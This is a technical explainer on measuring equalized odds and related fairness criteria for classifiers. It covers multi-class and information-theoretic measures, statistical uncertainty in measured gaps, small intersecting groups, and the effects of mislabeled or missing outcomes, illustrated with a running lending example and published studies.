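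For each kind of borrower, the lender's predictions are correct equally often in both groups. Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment*, call this diagonal equality, because correct predictions lie on the diagonal of the confusion table. It is weaker than equalized odds because the kinds of mistakes can still differ between groups. Here, the lender is more likely to mistake late payers for defaulters in Group 1 than in Group 0, and less likely to mistake them for people who pay on time. Off-diagonal equality requires every kind of mistake to be equally common in both groups. It is equivalent to equalized odds, because the mistake rates for each kind of borrower determine the rate of correct predictions.

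Many testers reduce the problem to yes-or-no questions by comparing one class with all the others combined. Grazioso and colleagues warn that this "one-versus-rest" approach can hide differences among the classes it merges. Suppose that in both groups, three people pay on time for every one who pays late. The lender then predicts default for 12.5% of non-defaulters in Group 0 (0.75 × 0.10 + 0.25 × 0.20) and 12.5% in Group 1 (0.75 × 0.05 + 0.25 × 0.35). The test for default shows no gap in either rate, although the lender treats both on-time and late payers differently by group.

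A tester can summarize the table by its largest gap, which is 0.15. *Fairness in multi-class multi-group classification problems via contextial coherent risk measures* (2026) describes a similar approach, which limits how far any group's rate may be from the population's for every true and predicted class. The tester can also add up the absolute gaps in each row and halve the total to get the total variation distance, which is 0.05 for people who pay on time, 0.15 for those who pay late and 0 for those who default. The tester can then report the largest of these three distances or their average, weighted by class size. With three on-time payers for every late payer and every defaulter, the average is 0.06.

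The measures used to evaluate a method can be weaker than the constraints used to train it. Boubekraoui and colleagues train with the full set of inequalities and report improvements in fairness of up to 92% across seven multi-class data sets. But their equal opportunity difference uses only the diagonal, so it would be zero for the lender above. To compute their average odds difference, they treat each class as a one-versus-rest problem, average the signed gaps in true and false positive rates, and take the largest result. With the same mix of borrowers, this measure would be 0.0375, a quarter of the largest gap.

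### Conditional mutual information

Conditional mutual information combines all the cells into one number, whatever the number of classes and groups:

I(Ŷ; A | Y) = Σ P(y) × Σ P(ŷ, a | y) × log [P(ŷ, a | y) ÷ (P(ŷ | y) × P(a | y))]

The first sum runs over true labels, and the second over combinations of prediction and group. The fraction compares the actual share of people in a cell with the share we would expect if prediction and group were independent given the true label. Natural logarithms give the answer in nats, and logarithms to base 2 give it in bits. For the lender in the running example, with a yes-or-no prediction and two groups, the terms are:

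| True label | Decision and group | Actual share | Share if independent | Term (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would repay | Accepted, Group 0 | 0.48 | 0.456 | +0.0246 |
| Would repay | Refused, Group 0 | 0.12 | 0.144 | −0.0219 |
| Would repay | Accepted, Group 1 | 0.28 | 0.304 | −0.0230 |
| Would repay | Refused, Group 1 | 0.12 | 0.096 | +0.0268 |
| Would default | Accepted, Group 0 | 0.08 | 0.104 | −0.0210 |
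| Would default | Refused, Group 0 | 0.32 | 0.296 | +0.0249 |
| Would default | Accepted, Group 1 | 0.18 | 0.156 | +0.0258 |
| Would default | Refused, Group 1 | 0.42 | 0.444 | −0.0233 |

The terms add up to 0.0065 for repayers and 0.0064 for defaulters. Half of the applicants would repay, so the conditional mutual information is the average of the two, about 0.0064 nats or 0.0093 bits.

Single terms can be negative, but their total for each true label cannot, because it is a Kullback–Leibler divergence. This measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero only if the two are the same. The conditional mutual information is therefore zero exactly when the actual shares match those expected under independence for every true label, which is the definition of equalized odds. The lender's two opposite gaps both increase it, whereas they cancel in the average odds difference.

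Someone who knows only whether an applicant would repay has 0.97 bits of uncertainty about the applicant's group. Learning the lender's decision reduces that uncertainty by an average of 0.0093 bits, or about 1%.

Xu (2026), in *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier*, proves a limit on what an auditor could detect. Suppose the auditor assigns numbers between −1 and 1 to the predictions and to the groups, chosen so that both average zero among people with the same true label. The size of their covariance, which measures how much they vary together, is then at most √(2I) when averaged across labels, where I is the conditional mutual information in nats. For the lender this limit is 0.11, while comparing acceptance with group membership in this way gives about 0.05, so the limit can be well above what a particular test finds.

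### Xu's estimator and experiments

The calculation in the table is a plug-in estimate, which uses observed shares in place of true probabilities. Xu uses a smooth version of it as a penalty during training. For each true label, the method averages the model's predicted probabilities within each group and measures how far each group's average is from the average for everyone with that label.

The ordinary plug-in estimate tends to be too high. In large samples of n people, the excess is about

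(number of true classes) × (number of predicted classes − 1) × (number of groups − 1) ÷ 2n

The formula gives 0.0005 nats for the lender's 2,000 applicants and 0.59 nats for one of Xu's tasks, which has 20 occupations, nine racial groups and 2,576 people. The approximation is unreliable with so few people per cell, and Xu treats the formula only as a reference for the smooth version, but the 0.59 figure suggests how misleading a raw estimate could be.

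Xu tested the method on the Adult income data, the COMPAS records, a bank's marketing records (with marital status as the protected attribute), about 203,000 celebrity photographs, and occupation data from the American Community Survey. The table compares it with the best competing model among those whose average gap in error rates was at most 0.01. These models make decisions at random according to their predicted probabilities.

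| Data | Accuracy, Xu's method | Accuracy, best rival | AUC, Xu's method | AUC, best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| COMPAS | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Bank | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.62 |

Xu's method had the highest AUC on all three datasets, but adversarial training had the highest accuracy on Adult and Bank. In adversarial training, a second model is trained to predict the group from the main model's output, and the main model is trained to make that prediction harder. Its AUC was no higher than 0.60 on Adult and 0.52 on Bank, so it was little better than chance at ranking people. A model that ranks people this poorly can still have high accuracy if most of them have the same outcome.

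The results for fixed yes-or-no decisions were weaker. None of the models trained with Xu's method kept the average gap within 0.01 on Adult or COMPAS. On the photographs, where the task was to predict smiling, several other methods appeared fair once a threshold turned their probabilities into decisions, although the probabilities still depended on gender. On the occupation data, Xu's method reduced the conditional mutual information smoothly without splitting the problem into yes-or-no questions. But on a larger version of that data, with 576,000 people, one adversarial method also performed well.

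### Why the number is hard to interpret as harm

Conditional mutual information does not show which group is disadvantaged or which kind of mistake is involved. Its value stays the same if the two groups swap both their treatment within each true label and their shares of each label. It also combines group differences in wrongly refused loans with those in wrongly granted loans, weighting them by how common each true label is and not by how much damage each mistake does.

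Conditional mutual information also depends on group size. Suppose Group 1 made up only 1% of repayers and 1% of defaulters, with the same true and false positive rates as before. Both gaps would still be 0.10, and a person in Group 1 who would repay would be no better off. But the conditional mutual information would fall from 0.0064 to 0.0003 nats, because the decision reveals little about group membership when almost everyone belongs to Group 0.

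### Outcomes that are amounts

Some systems predict an amount, such as how much of a loan a borrower will repay. Equalized odds then requires predictions to have the same distribution in both groups among people with the same outcome. In a real data set, there may be only one person who repaid exactly $5,137.42, with nobody in the other group to compare them to.

The obvious remedy is to divide outcomes into bins, such as $4,000 to $6,000, but the groups' average outcomes may still differ within a bin. If people in this bin repaid $5,200 on average in Group 0 and $4,800 in Group 1, even a perfect predictor would show a gap of $400. Narrower bins reduce this problem but contain fewer people.

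Steinberg, Reid and O'Callaghan (2020), in *Fairness Measures for Regression via Probabilistic Classification*, avoid bins by asking how much the prediction helps to guess someone's group once the outcome is known. Their method for estimating conditional mutual information works as follows:

1. Train a classifier to estimate the probability of each group from the true outcome alone.
2. Train another to estimate it from the true outcome and the system's prediction together.
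3. For each person, divide the probability that the second classifier gives to the person's actual group by the probability from the first, and take the logarithm.
4. Average these logarithms over everyone.
5. Divide by the uncertainty about group that remains when only the outcome is known, which puts the result on a scale from 0 to 1.

The running example shows why this works. For a repayer in Group 0 whom the lender accepts, the probability of being in Group 0 is 0.600 given the outcome alone and 480/760, or 0.632, given both the outcome and the decision. The logarithm of the second probability divided by the first is 0.051. Averaging this logarithm over all 2,000 applicants gives 0.0064 nats, the same as before, and dividing by the remaining uncertainty of 0.673 nats gives 0.0096. With a continuous outcome, classifiers replace the counts and estimate these probabilities from people with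 similar outcomes.

Steinberg and colleagues also use the two classifiers to estimate a density ratio. They divide the odds of belonging to Group 1, given outcome and prediction, by the odds given the outcome alone, and average the result. A value of 1 means equality. They tried both measures on simulated data for 1,000 people:

| Simulated predictions | Density ratio | Normalized mutual information |
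|---|---|---|
| Same distribution of errors in both groups | 1.02 | −0.006 |
| Different average error | 9.71 | 0.89 |
| Different spread of errors | 1.73 | 0.32 |

The small negative value is an artefact of estimation. The density ratio is less stable, because one person with a probability near zero in the denominator can dominate the average. With several groups, it also needs a separate calculation for each pair. Both measures depend on how good the classifiers are. If the second classifier does no better than the first, the predictions may be fair or the second classifier may be poor, and Steinberg and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to tell which.

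Partial correlation, which Darlington's criterion used, is much simpler to calculate and also works if the protected attribute is continuous, such as age. But it detects only linear relationships, so it would be close to zero in the last row of the table, where the average prediction for a given outcome is the same in both groups and only the spread differs. Kernel measures can detect more general relationships. They check whether people with similar predictions also tend to have similar ages, after allowing for similarity in outcomes, so the results depend on how the tester defines "similar".

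Another approach is to estimate the probability densities directly, but Xu notes that the accuracy of simple methods falls exponentially as the number of dimensions grows. Xu's estimator requires both the outcome and the protected attribute to be categorical, and Steinberg and colleagues' method requires a categorical attribute. To use either method for age, a tester has to divide people into age bands, which can hide differences within each band.

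## How much of a measured gap could be chance?

Error rates computed from a sample of applicants are only estimates of how the classifier treats people like them. Hardt and colleagues treated the share of people in each cell as known, reasoning that a tester can estimate those shares very accurately when groups and outcomes are fairly balanced. That is reasonable for their 301,536 credit scores, but not for an audit of a few hundred loans.

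### The standard error of a gap

Suppose each of n repayers in a group has the same chance p of getting a loan, independently of the others. The group's observed true positive rate then has a variance of p(1 − p)/n. The two groups contain different people, so the variance of the difference between their rates is the sum of the two variances. Its square root is the standard error, the typical distance between the observed gap and the true one:

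standard error of ΔTPR = √[p₀(1 − p₀)/n₀ + p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁]

For the lender in the running example, using the observed rates for p₀ and p₁ gives a standard error of √(0.80 × 0.20/600 + 0.70 × 0.30/400) = 0.028. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimated gap of −0.10, from about −0.155 to −0.045. If the tester repeated the study many times with new applicants, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true gap. This interval excludes zero, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

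With a tenth of the data and the same rates, the standard error would be 0.089 and the interval would run from about −0.27 to +0.07. The measured gap would then be compatible with a large disadvantage for Group 1, no gap, or a small advantage.

The n in the formula is the number of repayers in a group, not the number of members. With a medical test for a disease that affects 1% of people, only about 100 people in a group of 10,000 count towards the true positive rate. If that rate is 0.80, its standard error is 0.04. This smaller n is why Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, found wider intervals for equal opportunity than for demographic parity on the same records.

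The smaller group usually limits the precision. If the lender had a hundred times as many repayers in Group 0 but the same number in Group 1, the standard error would fall only from 0.028 to 0.023.

### How many people does a test need?

No sample can prove that a gap is exactly zero. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors*, add that a sample may not even allow equal rates. If one group has two repayers and another has three, the possible true positive rates are 0, 1/2 and 1 in the first group and 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 in the second. The rates match only if the classifier accepts all the repayers or none of them.

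Woodworth and colleagues therefore test for approximate equalized odds. Their test flags a classifier if the larger of its two observed gaps exceeds α/2. They prove that, with probability above 1 − δ, it clears a classifier with no true gap and flags one with a true gap of at least α, provided that the number of people exceeds

16 × log(32/δ) ÷ (α² × share of the rarest combination of group and label)

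For the lender, the rarest combinations each make up 20% of applicants. With α = 0.10 and δ = 0.05, the formula requires about 52,000 people. Under the usual normal approximation, about 4,200 would be enough. The formula gives a larger number because it holds for every classifier without approximation, so it is mainly useful for showing how the required number grows. Halving the gap the test must detect quadruples the number of people needed, and making the rarest combination ten times rarer multiplies that number by ten.

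Cautious formulas can also make a data set look less useful than it is. In *Is Your Classifier Actually Biased?*, Ethayarajh (2020) considered a language system that is 5 percentage points more accurate on sentences with stereotypical gender roles. Using Bernstein's inequality, another bound that doesn't rely on the normal approximation, he calculated that a tester would need 11,903 sentences to call the system biased with 95% confidence. WinoBias, the largest suitable data set at the time, has 3,160. But the ordinary formula for a difference between two rates requires only about 1,540 sentences, even with the largest possible variance, so WinoBias would be large enough if its sentences can count as independent.

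### Testing both rates

Equalized odds requires two tests, one more than equal opportunity. If both true gaps are zero and the tester checks each at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95² = 9.75%. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. Each interval then has 97.5% confidence and extends 2.24 standard errors on either side of the estimate. For the lender, the interval is −0.163 to −0.037 for the gap in true positive rates and +0.039 to +0.161 for the gap in false positive rates, so both still exclude zero.

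A single test can also check the true and false positive rates together. Its statistic is twice the number of people times the conditional mutual information in nats. For two groups and a yes-or-no prediction, the statistic exceeds 5.99 in only about 5% of large samples if equalized odds holds. The lender's value is about 26. With a tenth of the data in the same proportions, it would be 2.6, far too small to rule out chance.

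### Resampling the data

Some summaries, such as the larger of two gaps, have no simple formula for their standard error, so testers often use the bootstrap. They draw people at random from the test data, with replacement, until they have a new sample as large as the original, and compute the summary for that sample. They repeat both steps thousands of times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. For the lender's gap in true positive rates, this would give nearly the same interval as the standard error formula.

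The bootstrap fails when a group is tiny, because it can only reuse the outcomes already in the sample. Suppose the classifier accepts all five repayers in a group. Every resample will also have a rate of 100%, so the bootstrap estimate of uncertainty is zero. Yet a true rate of 70% would produce five acceptances out of five about 17% of the time. The standard error formula fails in the same way, since p(1 − p) is zero when p is 1.

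Ferrara and colleagues measured gaps in acceptance rates in the Adult income data. One subgroup, girls under 18 whose race is recorded as "Other", had only two members in the test data. The formula and the bootstrap both gave an interval from −0.204 to −0.192, which is far too narrow for a sample of two. The two methods also agreed for a subgroup of 1,522 people, where both were reliable.

Even with large groups, resampling the test data covers only one source of uncertainty. It holds the classifier fixed, so it doesn't show how much the gap would change if the developer retrained the classifier on different data.

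### Why summary gaps come out too large

A signed gap is right on average because errors in one direction balance errors in the other. Taking its absolute value removes this balance, so if there is no true gap, every error makes the absolute gap larger than zero.

Suppose the lender treated both groups alike, accepting 76% of repayers and 26% of defaulters in each. In a sample of 200 applicants with the usual mix, the absolute gap in true positive rates would still average about 0.07 by chance. The equalized odds difference, which is the larger of the gaps in true and false positive rates, would average about 0.10, the same as the common tolerance. With 2,000 applicants, the equalized odds difference would average about 0.03.

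The largest gap expected by chance grows with the number of groups compared. Suppose ten groups all have a true positive rate of 0.80 and the sample contains 50 repayers from each. The standard error of each group's measured rate is √(0.80 × 0.20/50) = 0.057. The difference between the highest and lowest of ten such estimates averages about 3.1 standard errors, or about 0.17, even though the true rates are equal.

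Lum and colleagues confirmed this upward bias for six summaries by simulating 5,000 people split evenly into 5 to 150 groups. The bias grew with the number of groups. A developer could therefore conclude that a model treats people less equally by language than by age only because the data contain more languages (40) than age bands (15).

For the variance between groups, the size of the bias is known exactly:

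expected observed variance = true variance + average sampling variance

In the example with ten groups, each rate has a sampling variance of 0.80 × 0.20/50 = 0.0032, so the observed variance will average 0.0032 even though the true variance is zero. Lum and colleagues therefore subtract an estimate of the average sampling variance from the observed variance, and replace any negative result with zero. Statisticians have used this correction since the 1950s, and it is common in meta-analysis, where researchers ask whether studies differ by more than chance would explain.

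The corrected variance still needs a confidence interval, and the ordinary bootstrap gives a bad one. The observed rates already contain one round of sampling noise, and resampling adds another. Lum and colleagues correct for both by subtracting roughly twice the sampling variance from the result of each resample. They compared the methods on simulated data with 5,000 people in 100 groups, and counted how often a 95% interval contained the true variance in 1,000 repetitions:

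| Group sizes and true rates | No correction | One correction | Double correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal sizes, equal rates | 0% | 0% | 99.7% |
| Unequal sizes, equal rates | 0% | 0% | 99.3% |
| Equal sizes, unequal rates | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |
| Unequal sizes, unequal rates | 10.4% | 60.4% | 93.0% |

When the groups were in fact identical, the uncorrected intervals missed the truth every time.

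Lum and colleagues then trained a classifier on the Adult data and compared its true positive rates across eight age groups and five racial groups. The smallest age group made up 0.1% of the test data, or about 15 people. Without the correction, the intervals excluded zero for both age and race, which suggested clear differences. With the double correction, they included zero, so there was not enough data to tell whether the rates differed.

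The correction works for the variance but not for the gap between the highest and lowest rates, which many toolkits report. But the variance is harder to interpret, because it is in squared units and doesn't identify the group that fares worst.

### Small and intersecting groups

Combining attributes quickly produces many small groups. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues, 2024) calculates that three yes-or-no attributes, three categories of gender, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities produce 2,592 groups. Testing each group at the 5% level would produce about 130 false alarms if the classifier treated everyone equally.

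Kearns and colleagues multiply each group's gap by the group's share of the population, so that noisy results from small groups count for less. Himmelreich and colleagues object that this also lowers the standard for small groups. If the weighted gap may be at most 0.01, a classifier can never fail on a group that makes up less than 1% of the population, even if it is wrong about all the group's members and right about everyone else. A developer could also pass by collecting less data on a group.

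Ferrara and colleagues choose the test based on the size of the counts. To compare a subgroup's acceptance rate with everyone else's, they count the people accepted and refused in each group. If all four counts are at least 30, they use the standard error formula. Otherwise they use a Bayesian method, which starts from a prior (a distribution of how plausible each set of rates was before seeing the data), updates it with the counts, and gives the interval that contains 95% of the resulting probability. They report a violation if the interval excludes zero.

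For the two girls in the Adult data, the Bayesian interval was much wider, running from −0.190 to +0.488 instead of −0.204 to −0.192. But it depended heavily on the prior. With a prior based on the training data, it ran from −0.236 to +0.037. For the subgroup of 1,522 people, all the priors gave similar results.

Ferrara and colleagues also worked out when a group is too small to test. If the classifier rejects half of all people, their test detects a disadvantage in a group of ten only if the classifier rejects at least nine of them. If it rejects 90% of all people, the test can detect a disadvantage only in groups of at least 35, and in a group of 35 only if the classifier rejects every member.

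They compared their test with a fixed limit of 0.1 on the COMPAS and Adult data, splitting each data set into training and test records in 20 different ways. For one small COMPAS subgroup, the gap exceeded the fixed limit in about half of the splits, but their test never found a violation. For one large Adult subgroup, their test detected a gap too small to exceed the fixed limit. Most of these experiments concern demographic parity, but the same method works for equal opportunity if it is applied only to people with Y = 1.

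A developer can also account for uncertainty during training. Many training methods penalize every observed gap, so a model may lose accuracy by removing gaps that were only noise. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) proposes a penalty that acts mainly on gaps too large to be plausible as chance. It measures success by the "significant excess", which is the distance from zero to the nearest end of the gap's confidence interval, or zero if the interval includes zero. The lender's significant excess is 0.045 for true positive rates but would be zero with a tenth of the data.

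The experiments used groups defined by three or four attributes. In the Adult training data, which the design kept deliberately small, there were 228 groups with an average of 20 members, of whom only about 5 had the favourable outcome. The table gives the log loss on new data, which is lower when the predicted probabilities are better. It compares the most accurate models that at least halved the average significant excess for equal opportunity:

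| Data | Significance-aware penalty | Penalty on every gap |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.383 | 0.411 |
| COMPAS | 0.625 | 0.634 |
| German credit | 0.535 | 0.536 |
| Taiwanese credit | 0.448 | 0.453 |
| American health coverage | 0.520 | 0.522 |

The new penalty did better on every data set, but by very little on most of them, and the comparison uses the measure the penalty was designed to reduce. The improvement came partly from the significance test and partly from replacing the model's probabilities with values close to its final yes-or-no decisions, which made a large difference on Adult. Removing the significance threshold had no effect on COMPAS. The threshold mattered most on the German data, where almost no gap was significant. Without it, a strong penalty raised the log loss from about 0.53 to 0.69, the same as giving everyone a probability of one half.

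*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* acknowledges that the penalty does little to reduce a real gap when the group has too few members to distinguish it from chance. Collecting more data on the group would help, but no choice of penalty can replace that data.

### A recidivism study with implausible certainty

A test can also make a result look far more certain than the data allow. In *Detecting Statistically Significant Fairness Violations in Recidivism Forecasting Algorithms*, Joshi (2025) trained four models on records from the US National Institute of Justice. He divided the data into 250 parts, or folds, and predicted each fold with a model trained on the others. He then calculated error rates for Black people and white people in each fold, and compared the two groups' averages with a t-test (the difference divided by its standard error). For equalized odds, he tested each of the two rates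 at the 2.5% level, a Bonferroni correction for running two tests.

In one model, white people who did not reoffend received a favourable prediction more often than Black people who did not reoffend, by 7.1 percentage points, with a t-statistic of 76.79. This implies that the rates varied by only about 1 percentage point from fold to fold. Joshi reports 250,000 observations, but his tables of predictions add up to 25,750 people, or 103 per fold. On average, a fold would contain about 44 white and 59 Black people. If half of each group did not reoffend, changing one prediction would move a group's rate in that fold by 3 to 5 percentage points, and chance alone would make the rates vary by about 10 percentage points.

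Applying the ordinary formula to all 25,750 people, again assuming that half did not reoffend, gives a standard error of about 0.009. The gap of 0.071 is then about 8 standard errors from zero instead of 77, which is still strong evidence. The same model's gap in false positive rates was only 0.018. Joshi reports a t-statistic of 30 for that gap, but the ordinary formula gives about 2, which is close to the threshold for significance.

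Joshi also used one-sided tests, which detect only gaps that disadvantage Black people. Equalized odds is violated by a gap in either direction, so a test of it should be two-sided.

### Showing that a gap is small

Groups may have different rates even when a test finds no significant gap. Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, point out that a test on a small sample can miss a serious violation, while a very large sample will make even a trivial gap significant. For example, in their audit of 34 car insurers in Illinois, every insurer had a statistically significant result in a test for proxy discrimination, but only 16 exceeded the threshold for a result large enough to matter.

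To show that a gap is small, Huang and Hooker recommend equivalence testing, which Donald Schuirmann introduced in 1987 to show that two drugs have equivalent effects. The tester sets a tolerance in advance and has to reject the assumption that the true gap lies outside it. This takes two one-sided tests, one for gaps below the negative limit and one for gaps above the positive limit. If both tests reject at the 5% level, the tester can conclude that the gap is within the tolerance. This is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies between the limits.

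Huang and Hooker allow three verdicts: pass, fail and insufficient information. Here an interval entirely inside the tolerance counts as a pass, one entirely outside it as a fail, and anything else as insufficient information. The lender's gap in true positive rates would give these results:

| Data | Observed gap | 90% interval | Tolerance 0.05 | Tolerance 0.10 | Tolerance 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
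| 2,000 applicants | −0.10 | −0.146 to −0.054 | Fail | Insufficient | Pass |
| 200 applicants | −0.10 | −0.246 to +0.046 | Insufficient | Insufficient | Insufficient |
| 200 applicants, both rates 0.75 | 0 | −0.145 to +0.145 | Insufficient | Insufficient | Pass |

In the last row the observed rates are identical, yet 200 applicants are too few to show that the true gap is below 0.10.

For equalized odds, both gaps have to pass. This doesn't require a Bonferroni correction, because the tester declares success only if both tests succeed, and adding a test can only make that harder. The lender's gap in false positive rates has a 90% interval from +0.055 to +0.145, so it also passes at a tolerance of 0.15.

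A regulator who wants to penalize a company needs the opposite test, which assumes that the gap is within the tolerance until the data show otherwise. Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026), in *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, develop one for gaps in a direction chosen in advance, and *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) describes a version for both directions. Tang and colleagues certify a violation only if a lower confidence bound on the gap exceeds the tolerance. With the ordinary formula, the lender's 95% lower bound is 0.054, which is high enough to certify a violation of a 0.05 limit but not of a 0.10 limit. For early warnings, where a missed problem may be worse than a false alarm, Tang and colleagues offer more sensitive tests that produce more false alarms near the limit.

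The choice of starting assumption also affects the incentive to collect data. Himmelreich and colleagues show this with minimum rates that every group must reach. An "optimist" assumes that every group reaches the minimum until the data show otherwise, and a "pessimist" assumes that some group falls short. With 2,000 applicants, the optimist would accept the claim that the true positive rate is at least 0.74 in both groups, while the pessimist would accept only 0.66. With 200 applicants and the same observed rates, the optimist would accept 0.82 and the pessimist only 0.58, so a lender judged by the optimist's rule looks better with less data.

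In their experiments on benchmark data sets, the optimist's figure still tended to rise as they added data, because the models became more accurate. A larger test sample doesn't make a model more accurate once a lender has finished training it, so the lender gains from collecting one only under the pessimist's rule.

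## What happens when true labels or group labels are wrong or missing?

Tests of equalized odds and equal opportunity assume that the tester knows everyone's true label and group. Lenders, courts and hospitals often have wrong or missing data on one or both. A larger sample narrows the confidence interval but doesn't correct these records.

### Wrong labels

Suppose the lender's records cover all 2,000 applicants but list 10% of Group 1's repayers as defaulters, and these mistakes have nothing to do with its loan decisions. Of the 40 people affected, the lender accepted 28 and refused 12. The tester then sees this table:

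| Group 1 | Accepted | Refused | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded as repayers | 252 | 108 | TPR = 252/360 = 0.70 |
| Recorded as defaulters | 208 | 432 | FPR = 208/640 = 0.325 |

The true positive rate stays at 0.70 because the mistakes remove the same share of accepted and refused repayers. The false positive rate rises from 0.30 to 0.325 because some repayers now count as defaulters, and the lender accepts repayers more often than defaulters. A test of equal opportunity still gives the right answer, but a test of equalized odds overstates the gap in false positive rates (0.125 instead of 0.10).

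Labeling errors don't cancel out when they occur at the same rate in both groups. If the records also list 10% of Group 0's repayers as defaulters, that group's measured false positive rate rises from 0.20 to 0.278, and the gap shrinks to 0.047. Group 0 is affected more because it has more repayers and fewer real defaulters, so mislabeled repayers make up a larger share of its recorded defaulters. The same mistakes would make the competitor that exactly satisfies equalized odds appear to violate it, with measured false positive rates of 0.28 and 0.24.

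Label errors that depend on the prediction also distort the true positive rate. If the lender had refused all 40 of the mislabelled people in Group 1, that group's measured rate would be 280/360, or 0.78, and the gap would nearly disappear. If it had accepted all 40, the rate would be 240/360, or 0.67, and the gap would grow to 0.13.

Labels can be wrong far more often than this. *Quantifying and mitigating the impact of label errors on model disparity metrics* (2023) cites a check that found errors in 30% of the labels for 1,000 random examples from a Google data set on emotions.

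### Arrest as a stand-in for offending

Researchers who test tools such as COMPAS want to know who reoffended, but the records show only whom police arrested again. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) cites surveys in which white Americans are at least as likely as Black Americans to use or sell drugs, although Black Americans are more than twice as likely to be arrested for drug offences. For violent crime, the limited evidence suggests unequal policing matters much less.

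Fogliato and colleagues reanalysed ProPublica's COMPAS figures, assuming that some white defendants had reoffended without being caught. For simplicity, they also assumed that police never arrest innocent people and that Black defendants' records are correct, though they extended the method to errors in both groups.

COMPAS marked 23% of the white defendants with no new arrest as higher risk, and 52% of those with one. Correcting the records would move white defendants who reoffended but were not arrested from the "did not reoffend" row to the "reoffended" row. If COMPAS had marked more than 23% of them as higher risk, the white false positive rate would fall further below the Black rate of 45%. If it had marked fewer than 52% of them, the white false negative rate would rise further above the Black rate of 28%. Both gaps would grow if the percentage marked as higher risk were between 23%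 and 52%, and no percentage would make both smaller.

COMPAS's unequal error rates may not merely reflect different rates of reoffending, although this is a common defence of the tool. If 12% of white defendants had reoffended undetected, the two groups would have reoffended equally often. Fogliato and colleagues find that the gaps in error rates would then be even larger under most assumptions about which of these hidden reoffenders COMPAS had marked as high risk.

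Their method is a sensitivity analysis, which calculates how far a result could change under a given amount of error. Suppose the lender's original table is what the records show, but up to 40 of Group 1's recorded defaulters would in fact repay. If there are h such people, the true positive rate lies between

280/(400 + h) and (280 + h)/(400 + h)

The lower limit applies if the lender refused all of them, and the upper limit if it accepted all of them. For h = 40, the limits are 0.64 and 0.73, so Group 1's disadvantage is between 0.07 and 0.16. Even if all 180 accepted defaulters in Group 1 were really repayers, its rate would be 460/580, or 0.79, still below Group 0's 0.80. Errors of this kind in Group 1's records therefore cannot account for the whole gap.

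The limits are often much less informative. The measured AUC of COMPAS for white defendants is 0.69. If 5% of them were hidden reoffenders, the true AUC could be anywhere from 0.63 to 0.76. If 12% were, it could be anywhere from 0.51 (almost chance) to 0.84.

### The applicants a lender refuses

A real lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. The lender sees only these counts:

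| | Accepted, repaid | Accepted, defaulted | Refused, outcome unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 0 | 480 | 80 | 440 |
| Group 1 | 280 | 180 | 540 |

The false negatives and true negatives are now combined in one column, so the lender cannot calculate a true or false positive rate. If it uses only the people whose labels it knows, it gets a true positive rate of 480/480 in Group 0 and 280/280 in Group 1. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) point out in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* that the gap measured this way is always zero, however unfair the decisions are.

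The problem is harder to notice when a lender tests a new classifier on its past customers. Suppose the new classifier accepts 90% of the repayers whom the old one accepted and 30% of the repayers whom the old one refused, in both groups. Among past customers, the true positive rate is 0.90 for each group. Among all repayers, it is 0.78 for Group 0 and 0.72 for Group 1, because the old classifier refused 20% of Group 0's repayers and 30% of Group 1's. Kallus and Zhou (2018) call this gap residual unfairness in *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*. They prove that, under certain conditions, a classifier adjusted to satisfy equal opportunity on past customers will still disadvantage the group that the old decisions disadvantaged.

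Without further assumptions, the lender knows almost nothing about the gap in true positive rates. Group 1's rate is 1 if none of its refused applicants would have repaid and 0.34 if all of them would have. Group 0's rate is 1 and 0.52 in the same two cases. Group 1's rate minus Group 0's could be anything from −0.66 to +0.48.

Modest assumptions narrow the possible size of the gap considerably. If between 20% and 30% of the refused applicants in each group would have repaid, Group 1's disadvantage is between 0.06 and 0.21. The lender can also calculate that the gap would disappear only if Group 0's refused applicants were about 2.1 times as likely to repay as Group 1's. Someone who knows the market can judge whether that is plausible.

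Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, developed a general version of this approach. The researcher sets a limit on how much the chance of default can differ between funded and unfunded applicants with the same recorded features, and the method calculates the resulting range for each error rate. The limit can come from related data, such as defaults on other credit products, or from random assignment of cases, for example to judges. If a strict and a lenient judge see similar defendants, the lenient judge's cases show what happens to some of the people the strict judge would detain.

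Rambachan and colleagues applied their method to personal loans at a large Australian bank. When they ignored unrecorded differences between funded and unfunded applicants, a benchmark credit score appeared more accurate for people with higher incomes. They then calculated a "breakdown" level, which is how large those differences would have to be for the accuracy gap to disappear.

### Filling in the missing outcomes

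A lender that wants a single estimate can reweight the applicants it accepted. If it accepted half of the applicants with certain features, it counts each of them twice, to also represent a similar applicant it refused. This fails if loan officers acted on something that isn't in the file, such as an impression from an interview, because the refused applicants may then differ from the accepted ones in ways the weights don't correct for. It also fails if the lender used a fixed cutoff, because there are no accepted applicants below the cutoff to reweight.

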